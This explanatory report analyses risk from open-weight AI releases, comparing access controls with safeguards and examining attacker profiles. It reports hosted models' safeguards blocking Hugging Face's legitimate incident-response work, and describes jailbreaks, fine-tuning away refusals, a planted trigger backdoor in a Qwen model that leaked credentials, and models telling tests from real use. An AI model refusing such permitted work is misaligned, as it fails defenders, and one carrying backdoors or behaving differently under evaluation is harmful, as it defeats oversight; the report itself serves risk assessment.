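# Threat models for open-weight AI: analysing risk when nobody controls access

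## What open weights are and what access controls do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hosted models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that the provider controls. People use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. The provider can decide who uses a hosted model, monitor what they do with it and cut off their access. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this with the copies other people hold.

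Before an open-weight release, developers and governments try to work out how much harm it could do. Analysts often start with the unrestricted-access assumption, a simplification in which every attacker under consideration has the model, with no safeguards, no monitoring and no limit on use. How accurate this is depends on how much control the developer had before publishing the weights and what it gives up by publishing them.

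### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. NTIA, the US Department of Commerce agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, describes weights as values that the model has learned in training. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, split into fragments called tokens, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. Running the finished model, which is called inference, does not change the weights. The program turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces an answer token by token. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can do this on their own machine or a rented one.

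Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on new data, for instance on text in a language that the developer neglected. This needs far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Other modifications need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, pruning deletes some weights, and merging combines several models into one.

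Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with a permissive licence, and an open-source AI model would also come with its training code and data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give Llama as the standard counter-example, since Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes only the code for running the model. The missing training data matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to know where a model's biases come from, but much less for misuse, because an attacker can run and fine-tune the model without them.

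### From internal use to public download

There are several arrangements between keeping a model inside the company and letting anybody copy it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. Gated download, which they do not list separately, belongs between hosted fine-tuning and public download.

| Level of release | What outsiders can do | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing | Provider |
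| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one app or website | Provider |
| API access (Claude 4) | Send requests from their own programs | Provider |
| API access with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Train the model further on the provider's machines | Provider |
| Gated download | Download the weights after approval | Provider and approved applicants |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone |
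| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | The same, and study the training, under licence terms | Anyone |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | Anyone |

While the weights stay on the provider's computers, the developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer loses these controls once others can download the weights, even through a gated download. Users must apply for access, but an approved applicant can give the file to somebody else. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1 as proof that restrictions on users are hard to enforce. Meta released it in early 2023 with limits on who could have it, and the weights soon leaked online.

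A developer decides model by model whether to release weights. It can open a closed model later, but it cannot undo a release. Some companies known for open weights have become more selective about which models they open. Alibaba launched the newest flagship of its Qwen series without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. DeepSeek has published conditions for future releases that include restrictions on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

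### Access controls and safeguards

Access controls limit who may use a model, for what purposes and how much, or revoke that use. Safeguards are meant to prevent harmful output, regardless of who requests it. Publishing a model's weights affects the two differently, although providers combine them so closely that they are easy to confuse.

Identity checks are the most familiar access control. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that, for some uses of Claude, the company asks individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may also request government ID, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Providers can also limit how much each customer uses, restrict their most dangerous capabilities to vetted customers, and ban accounts that break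 the rules.

Developers train some safeguards into the model so that it declines certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, and the most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block what looks harmful. Monitoring can be a safeguard, as when a provider scans a conversation to stop an answer, or it can support access control, as when a provider studies weeks of account activity to decide whom to ban.

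Anthropic's two models of June 2026 show how a provider can trade between blocking requests and knowing the customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, relying mainly on blocking requests to protect the riskiest capabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so for those capabilities Anthropic relied mainly on knowing the customer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use the model, for defensive cybersecurity.

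Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a blogger who had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so, recorded a reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A host can switch a model off completely, but it may be unable to block only some users if it does not know who they are.

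No such switch exists for a published model. The next table goes through the measures one at a time.

| Measure | Kind | What remains once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Access control | Nothing |
| Vetted tier | Access control | Nothing; everyone gets the same file |
| Usage limit | Access control | Nothing from the developer; the user's hardware and budget set the limit |
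| Monitoring | Both | Nothing by default; a company that hosts the model for others can watch its own customers |
| Account ban | Access control | Nothing from the developer; other hosts can ban their own customers |
| Withdrawal | Access control | Cooperating websites can stop new downloads; existing copies go on working |
| Licence terms | Access control | The legal obligation, which is hard to enforce |
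| Filters around the model | Safeguard | Whatever the user chooses to leave switched on |
| Trained refusals | Safeguard | They travel with the weights until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Removal of hazardous training data | Safeguard | Most of the effect, though a user can supply the missing information |

The measure in the last row holds up best because the developer acts before the model learns a dangerous capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such measures uniquely durable, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It adds that a model with search tools can still find and use dangerous information. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*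 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports clear successes in biology, but also a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for a working chain of software exploits, a request that Anthropic classes as clearly dangerous. He first needs an account, and the provider may ask for a passport. Unless he is approved for the vetted tier, he gets the version with stronger safeguards. A classifier should block his request (Anthropic's system then passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8). If the classifier misses it, the model may decline, as its developer trained it to. If the model answers, a classifier can still catch the output. If that fails too, analysts looking for patterns of misuse may find the exchange in the provider's records and close the account. A usage cap will also slow him down if he needs thousands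 of attempts.

Each of these controls can fail. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which sells the model, trained a new classifier and reports that it blocks this particular technique in over 99% of cases. US government testers judged the safeguards to be very strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but because Anthropic runs the model, it could apply the fix for every user at once.

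If the same person downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, nobody checks his identity, and he can leave any filter supplied with the weights switched off. The model may well refuse his request, because its refusal training is part of the weights. But he can fine-tune the refusals away, or use one of the thousands of open-weight text models that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. He can then make as many requests as his hardware allows, and no provider can log them or ban him. He is still limited by his equipment and skill, the model's ability, and his target's defences.

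The same applies to mistakes by the developer. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could have published a better version of that model, but users would not have had to install it.

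### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues describe, with useful qualifications, five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, irreversibility and weak monitoring.

Broader access means that anyone may have the weights, but people without expertise or affordable computing power may still be unable to use them. The unrestricted-access assumption does not account for this gap. Open-weight and hosted models differ only in degree in how far users can customise them. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards this way too, though the provider sets the methods and the price and can withdraw access to fine-tuning.

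Kapoor and colleagues define local use as the ability to adapt and run a model on one's own hardware without sending data to its developer. Hospitals and criminals both value this because it keeps their data private.

Irreversibility is the property with the fewest exceptions. A developer can ask websites to take the weights down, which will stop many casual users, but people can still pass copies directly to one another. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Monitoring is weak by default but can be strengthened. People run open models on their own machines, on general cloud services or on platforms that specialise in hosting models. Operators of the specialised platforms know which models their customers are running, so a developer could arrange some oversight with them. A careful attacker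 would go elsewhere, but some attackers are careless or lack the hardware to run a model themselves.

### What openness is good for

People want open weights for the same properties that worry risk analysts. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, often needs access to the weights. Hosted models are also harder to study because providers retire them, which prevents anyone from repeating an experiment, and because their filters can suppress the behaviour under study, such as toxic speech that researchers are trying to simulate. Some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data.

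The most obvious benefit of open weights is privacy, because banks and hospitals can use a model without sending confidential records to anyone else. Open weights also help competition, since a small firm can build on a model that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model without waiting for a large company to do it. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is governments favouring closed models at the expense of innovation and liberty.

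Open-weight models can also help defenders. Autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its security team wanted to use an AI model to analyse the logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on its systems. Fortune (2026) noted that this part of the disclosure drew more attention than the attack.

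That is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders, and that an open model can help when this happens. It does not show that open weights favour defence overall. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI helps attackers more, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues conclude that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

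### The parts of a threat model

More capable models require a detailed analysis of the danger, and the usual tool is a threat model. It describes who might cause harm, what means they have, the steps from intention to damage, and the defences in the way. The claim "Terrorists could use AI to make a weapon" becomes a threat model when it specifies how many people are involved, their training and budget, which steps they cannot manage today, what the model would contribute to those steps, and who might stop them.

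Publishing the weights changes every part of the threat model. The actors now include people a provider would have turned away. The means become the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it and giving it tools, rather than the model as released. Many of the steps move to private machines, where no provider can see them. The provider can no longer act as a defence, which leaves only refusals that fine-tuning can remove and whatever protection exists outside the model, such as software vendors that patch quickly or DNA-synthesis companies that screen their orders.

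Tse and colleagues build their risk thresholds from similar parts. They weigh the setting where people use a model, the sources of threat and the model's capability against the resilience of the society that receives it. So releasing the same weights could be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another, depending on how well society can absorb the harm.

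## When to assume that anyone can use the model without limits

A threat model for an open-weight release depends on who will download the model, what hardware they own, and whether they will remove its refusals. Nobody can observe these facts before the release, so the unrestricted-access assumption takes the worst case for each. This is often reasonable, but the assumption combines five claims, and publishing the weights does not make all of them true.

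### Five claims in one

| Claim | Effect of publishing the weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker obtains the model | True for anyone who wants a copy | Nobody screens downloads |
| Its safeguards are gone | Likelier | Users can remove them or find a derivative without them, but many never try |
| Nobody watches or can revoke use | True of revocation, likelier for watching | Existing copies go on working, though a company that rents out the model can watch its own customers |
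| Computing power, time and attempts are not limiting | Left open | The provider's usage cap disappears and the hardware bill remains |
| The attacker has the skill to modify and apply the model | Left open | A derivative saves him the modifying, but he still has to carry out the attack |

With a gated download, even the claim that every attacker obtains the model is only likelier, since somebody has to pass the file on.

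An open-weight model's safeguards are gone only for users who remove them or download a derivative from which somebody else already has. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* overstates this when it quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that the safeguards are "gone" and "effectively meaningless". The UK AI Security Institute describes removing them as quick and cheap, but Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive, and worry about the highly motivated ones. Downloading a derivative without safeguards takes almost no effort.

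The claim about monitoring is better supported. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. It could do this partly because those conversations ran through its own systems, unlike conversations with a downloaded model.

Publishing a model's weights gives the least support to the assumptions that anyone has the computing power and skill to use it. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so they expect the misuse risk from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Attackers also need skills beyond using the model. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 review, notes that somebody who has a weapon design must still produce the pathogen or toxin, which takes laboratory equipment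 and experience.

### How published evaluations word the assumption

Analysts who state the assumption rarely adopt all five claims. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The test assumed "a realistic adversary with technical expertise" who has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for the outputs one wants), can collect data on harmful tasks and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI therefore removed the safeguards completely but limited the attacker's budget and skill.

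The researchers did not test gpt-oss as released because determined attackers will not use it that way. On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score reflects its refusals and not how much biology it knows.

Tse and colleagues argue more generally that risk assessment must follow the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning whatever a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning. They argue that a release exposes the model to every kind of user at once, with no way to exclude some of them. They would assess a hosted model as its provider intends it to run, with refusals and monitoring in place. Using these different assumptions is defensible for setting thresholds, but a comparison of two forms of release has to assume the same attacker for both, because that attacker may be able to fine-tune away a hosted model's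 safeguards too.

A third version assumes unrestricted access to only the weaker of two models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) expects that "bad actors will likely have access" both to weaker open-weight models without guardrails and to stronger hosted models with extensive safety training. It gives two reasons: open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones, and modest fine-tuning removes the safeguards from open-weight models. The stronger model keeps its controls, so the attacker has to work around them, perhaps by asking it for help with only the harmless-looking parts of a task.

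*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states categorically that access protocols cannot apply to open-weight models, because the weights are by definition broadly accessible. This is true for the developer, but companies that host the model for others can still apply access protocols to their own users.

### The reasons for assuming the worst

The best argument for the assumption is that it gives an upper bound. If an analyst resolves every unknown about access in the attacker's favour, no real attacker will be better placed than the assumed one. The analyst also doesn't need data on criminals' hardware or terrorists' coding skills, which would probably be unavailable.

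An upper bound is more useful when a release cannot be undone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). A developer cannot correct an underestimate of attackers after publication, so it should leave a wider margin for error. It should also consider later attackers, who may have cheaper hardware and better fine-tuning methods. These reasons for caution do not show that attackers have the money or skill now.

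Some analysts borrow a rule from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus, as long as the key, which is easy to change, stays secret. Applied to a hosted model, the rule means that the provider should expect attackers to know how its filters work, though not that they can already bypass them. Once the weights are published, the developer has nothing like a key to change, so the rule applies to defences outside the model. For example, a DNA-synthesis company should screen its orders in a way that still works when customers have an excellent AI model of their own.

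People also apply the assumption to hosted models, reasoning that attackers can bypass the safeguards. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it (tricking it into compliance) or by splitting a harmful request into innocent ones. Open-weight models may make jailbreaking easier, because attackers can search them for flaws that similar closed models share. NTIA cites a method that researchers developed on Meta's Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

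A safeguard that attackers sometimes bypass is still different from no safeguard, because the provider can repair it and close the accounts of people it catches. An analysis can reasonably ignore these protections when estimating an upper bound on the risk, but ignoring them in a comparison of hosted and open release removes the difference that the comparison is meant to measure.

Theft is a more limited reason to make this assumption. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes protecting weights against theft and unauthorised copying as a critical challenge, and the draft European code of practice that he reviews calls for developers of the riskiest models to guard against thieves and insiders. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of the developer's access controls but may well keep the weights private. The assumption then holds only for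 that attacker, who is probably a capable one, unless the thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA 1.

A developer of a closed model may also assume unrestricted access because it expects somebody else to release an open equivalent before long. The assumption is then a forecast and needs a date. Restricting access for a few months before that date may help considerably, because software vendors can patch and laboratories can prepare in the meantime. If an equivalent model is coming regardless, attackers will soon have unrestricted access to that capability, but the developer's own release also adds less to the danger.

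The last reason is practical. Testers often do not know what controls will surround a model, and testing without any gives everybody a common baseline. Tse and colleagues say that before an open-weight release a developer must consider a range of modified versions, whereas a hosted provider can examine a single deployed system. The danger is that testers who leave out the controls also leave out tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or terminal. GitHub's *NTIA Submission 2024* (2024) argues that performance depends not only on the model but also on tools, safety modifications and the context of use. Uncertainty about controls is also hardly a reason for a company that will host its own model, since it should know its own filters.

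### What a low ceiling and a high ceiling allow

The assumption is much better at clearing a model than at condemning one. Let C be the risk that an analyst calculates with all five claims set to true, R the real risk and L the most risk he would accept. Every practical limit on attackers leaves the risk where it is or lowers it, so

R ≤ C.

If C ≤ L, then R ≤ L too, so the release is acceptable however easily attackers can use the model, and the analyst can stop there. The number of criminals who own the right hardware does not matter if the model would not help them much even with it.

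OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss came close to this pattern. Even after fine-tuning for harm, the model performed below o3 on the company's own tests overall, and o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as High risk. OpenAI therefore had little need to estimate how many people could afford a seven-figure training run. (It also considered how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models, some of which already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.)

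If C > L, the analyst knows only that R lies between zero and C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assumption implies ten successful attacks a year and that one would be tolerable. If half the attackers could really get the hardware and use the model competently, one should expect five attacks a year. If only one in a thousand could, one should expect an attack every hundred years. The ceiling of ten is consistent with either rate, so it doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable.

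The analyst also cannot use C to tell which form of release is safer. C is the same for a hosted model, a gated download and a public download of the same weights, because it excludes the controls that distinguish them. To choose between them, the analyst has to put the controls back and estimate how many attackers each would stop. NTIA listed this among the open questions in 2024, asking how much easier it is to augment an open model than to jailbreak a closed one, and how that varies with the model's size and the attacker's expertise.

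Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. An analyst who compares each new model only with the previous one could approve every release without noticing the total increase in risk.

### When the ceiling is too low

R ≤ C holds only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. The analyst can assume that the attacker has unlimited access, but capability has to be measured. Tests give only a lower bound on it, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or another month of training.

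Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests of prompts and answers give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that simulated tampering (modifying the weights as an attacker would) gives "tighter upper bounds". The first claim is right, but the second is overstated. A tampering test shows what one team achieved with the methods it tried, and another team might do better. The result is still a far better estimate of the worst case than a refusal rate.

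How much better an attacker could make the model perform than a test did depends on the effort that went into the test. OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods on gpt-oss. It also had several copies of the model answer a question and took the most common answer, which did not help, and it briefly tried other approaches for cybersecurity, with little effect. The model therefore seems unlikely to have much hidden capability, though a government with more money and its own secret data could perhaps find some. Leaving out attackers who could train such a model from scratch distorts the estimate less, because they hardly need the release.

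Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They add that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised performance, and that researchers do not understand these potential gains well in open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes scores harder to trust. If analysts assume unlimited access but rely on tests of the standard version, their "worst case" may be below what an ordinary skilled attacker can achieve.

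### The objection that deployment matters more

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for businesses that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced it on Microsoft's behalf. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the guidance's central claim: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The model, its use and the safeguards around it matter too. The guidance divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias) and 30 narrower types, many of which also apply to closed models.

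One objection is that assuming the worst about every open-weight model treats a bank's carefully monitored assistant the same as a criminal's private copy. The objection is right about the bank. Most of the guidance concerns cases where the company running the model would be the victim. For example, ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When researchers ran the model inside a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials when it encountered the trigger.

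Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use cryptographic signatures to check that they have the file the developer published, since behavioural testing cannot establish that. They also recommend filters, rate limits, access restrictions and human oversight around the model, because a company can update these faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute the weights.

An attacker who runs the model himself decides which controls to install, and he has no reason to install any. Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that provider-run safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The controls they recommend can stop accidents and attackers who have to go through somebody else's system, such as a fraudster manipulating a bank's assistant, but not misuse of a copy on the fraudster's own computer.

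In December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which combines the risk definitions with tests and further training to reduce the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, now uses the taxonomy to compare open-weight and proprietary models on both harmful and legitimate requests. A good score would help a company choose a model, but it would be weak evidence of how safe the model remains after an attacker has fine-tuned the safeguards away.

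NVIDIA has also argued more broadly that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about revocation. Both companies have a financial stake in the debate, since NVIDIA sells chips that people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Spotting the assumption in a risk report

A risk report can depend on unrestricted access without ever mentioning it. These questions help a reader find out:

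- **Does "anyone can download it" turn into "anyone can use it"?** If so, the report has assumed the hardware and the skill.
- **Are the safeguards "gone", or can somebody remove them?** The second wording leaves room to ask who, and at what cost.
- **Which version did the testers use?** A refusal rate for the released model implies that attackers will leave it unmodified. A score for a helpful-only version implies that they will not.
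- **What are the attacker's budget, deadline and number of attempts?** Where the report gives none, it may have assumed that they are unlimited, or the evaluators' own budget may be standing in for the attacker's.
- **Who did the difficult work in the test?** Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Their result is a ceiling for novices and should not pass for a typical case.
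- **Did every model in the comparison face the same attacker?** OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but left the rival open-weight models as they were. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the rivals, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is.
- **Whose controls does the report count?** A filter on a company's servers protects that company's copy.
- **What date does the estimate apply to?** "Attackers will have this anyway" can be false in March and true in December.
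- **Does the report go from a worst case to a probability, or to a preference for one form of release?** Either step needs evidence about real access, which the worst case does not contain.

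## Describing who might misuse the model

Even if every attacker has the model, a threat model still needs to specify how much biology the attacker knows, how many people help him, what he can spend and how long he will keep trying. The same weights could be useless to one person and decisive for another. Any test of a model represents some attacker, even if the evaluator never chose or described one, because the test has a budget, a time limit and somebody or something writing the prompts.

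Zhang describes a trial published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, which gave novices several frontier models and set them biosecurity tasks. These novices were about four times as accurate as novices who had only internet search. The trial is useful evidence about novices working on knowledge tasks, but it provides little evidence of how much the same models would help a trained virologist.

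Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker before testing starts, much as medical researchers and economists register their plans before a trial. An evaluator who chooses the attacker after seeing the scores can pick one against whom the model looks safe, perhaps without meaning to. Written assumptions also make results comparable. One company's figure for how much its model helps undergraduates can't sensibly be compared with another company's figure for experts. Zhang defends a shared framework even for companies that worry about different attackers, because a common vocabulary doesn't require them to agree and makes it easier to see where they disagree.

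### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's taxonomy, which he wrote as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University, divides an attacker's means into six attributes with 29 tiers in all. To profile an attacker, an evaluator chooses one tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers if unsure.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | S1 prompts a model through existing apps; S2 runs a model on his own setup; S3 builds tools and automated workflows around it; S4 changes the weights; S5 makes technical breakthroughs |
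| Prior domain knowledge (P) | P1 knows nothing relevant; P2 knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; P3 has some specific expertise and can plan an approach; P4 works and troubleshoots independently; P5 has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | C1 one person or a cluster of up to four; C2 roughly 4–12 people with an informal leader; C3 12–30 with defined roles; C4 30–100 under central command; C5 over 100, with formal ways of keeping knowledge |
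| Operational infrastructure (I) | I1 what anyone can buy or download; I2 restricted resources that somebody else controls, such as a university laboratory; I3 purpose-built resources of his own; I4 large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | F1 under $1,000; F2 $1,000–50,000; F3 $50,000–1 million; F4 $1–10 million; F5 over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | T1 under a day; T2 a day to a week; T3 a week to a month; T4 one to six months; T5 over six months |

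Technical sophistication covers only skill with AI, while domain knowledge covers biology, chemistry, hacking or whatever else the attack requires. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot get it all from written instructions. Infrastructure covers the resources an attacker can already use, and financial capacity covers what the attacker could still buy.

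Zhang based the money and time tiers on records of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. For time, he used 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, in which about 5% of the plotters planned for less than a day and 98% finished within three years. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders spend inside a network before somebody detects them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. He treats both as rough proxies. The records also mostly cover attacks carried out without AI, so they are better evidence about budgets and patience than about how quickly an attacker could work with a capable model.

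Zhang checked the taxonomy himself against published criteria for a well-formed taxonomy, but he reports no trial of it in use and did not test whether two evaluators would give the same attacker the same tiers. His own examples suggest they might not. He puts a researcher who has barely gone beyond consumer apps in S2, although his definition places that researcher in S1. He also puts a criminal gang in I3, the tier for attackers who own their infrastructure, although the gang rents its infrastructure.

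S4 is very broad, since it includes both someone who removes a model's refusals with a public tool and a team that can train a model from scratch. The taxonomy's profiles also describe only what an attacker could do, so an analyst who wants to estimate risk still has to ask how many such people exist and what they want.

### How developers describe attackers

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve frontier developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. He looked at cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker in either area, and Anthropic describes none for cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the same companies' policies by a research nonprofit, quotes the passages at greater length, sometimes from earlier versions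 of the policies.

| Developer | Attacker described | What a tester would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Magic (cyber) | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | Accomplices, equipment |
| Amazon (cyber) | "Moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations | Money, time, accomplices, equipment |
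| Microsoft (biological and similar weapons) | An expert with PhD-level education, or a medium-skilled person with a STEM education | Money, time, accomplices, equipment |
| Microsoft (cyber) | "Low-skilled", or "well-resourced and expert" | What these labels mean, and everything else |
| Google DeepMind (biological and similar weapons) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | What counts as low or medium, and everything else |
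| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None | Everything |

Magic, which develops coding models, asks whether students with a specified budget and three months would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". An evaluator could almost turn this description into a test by recruiting suitable students and giving them that money and time. Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert" attacker is too vague to test this way, because it could be a gang with $200,000 or an intelligence agency. Magic calls its capability levels illustrative, and a precise description can still be of the wrong attacker, but readers can see whom Magic had in mind and disagree.

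Small changes in wording matter too. In the version METR quotes, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and similar weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". The April 2026 version gives as its example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not belong to a state. A test that recruited state-level specialists to match the first wording might be too demanding for the second.

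xAI's earlier policy used a different kind of limit. Its models had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is a refusal rate, so it would reveal little about a downloaded copy.

Several companies want their tests to be realistic. Microsoft, for instance, wants evaluators to account for the resources attackers would have. Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only with respect to a particular attacker, so a company that hasn't described one cannot check whether its tests are realistic.

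Most of the detailed descriptions of who might misuse a model come from companies that mainly sell access to closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published any, although they have more need to think about attackers before release. Z.AI has since helped fill this gap with the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

### Ready-made types of attacker

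That framework uses a short list of attacker types instead of scoring separate attributes. Tse and colleagues distinguish four:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** fine-tune or edit the model on a single server, using public tools.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it.
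- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to an AI developer's own.

This list suits open-weight models because it sorts people by what they can do to the weights. It is less helpful for analysing the rest of an attack, since an accomplished virologist and a curious teenager both count as ordinary users if they only type questions into a chat window.

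In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five tiers: amateurs; opportunistic professionals; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading cyber-capable institutions running standard operations; and the most capable of those institutions running their top-priority operations. An attacker in the professional tier is one person with security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000. In the top tier, roughly a thousand specialists spend years and as much as $1 billion on a single operation.

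RAND wrote these tiers to help companies protect secret weights from thieves, and it excluded models whose weights are already public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to theft of the techniques behind AI models. Applying the tiers to misuse needs care, because stealing a model and causing harm with it take different skills. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction in its policy, where it expects that the people whom a model would help most with biological and similar weapons are unlikely to be a serious threat to steal it, judged against RAND's middle tier. This is reassuring only for closed models, because those people can download an open-weight model without stealing it.

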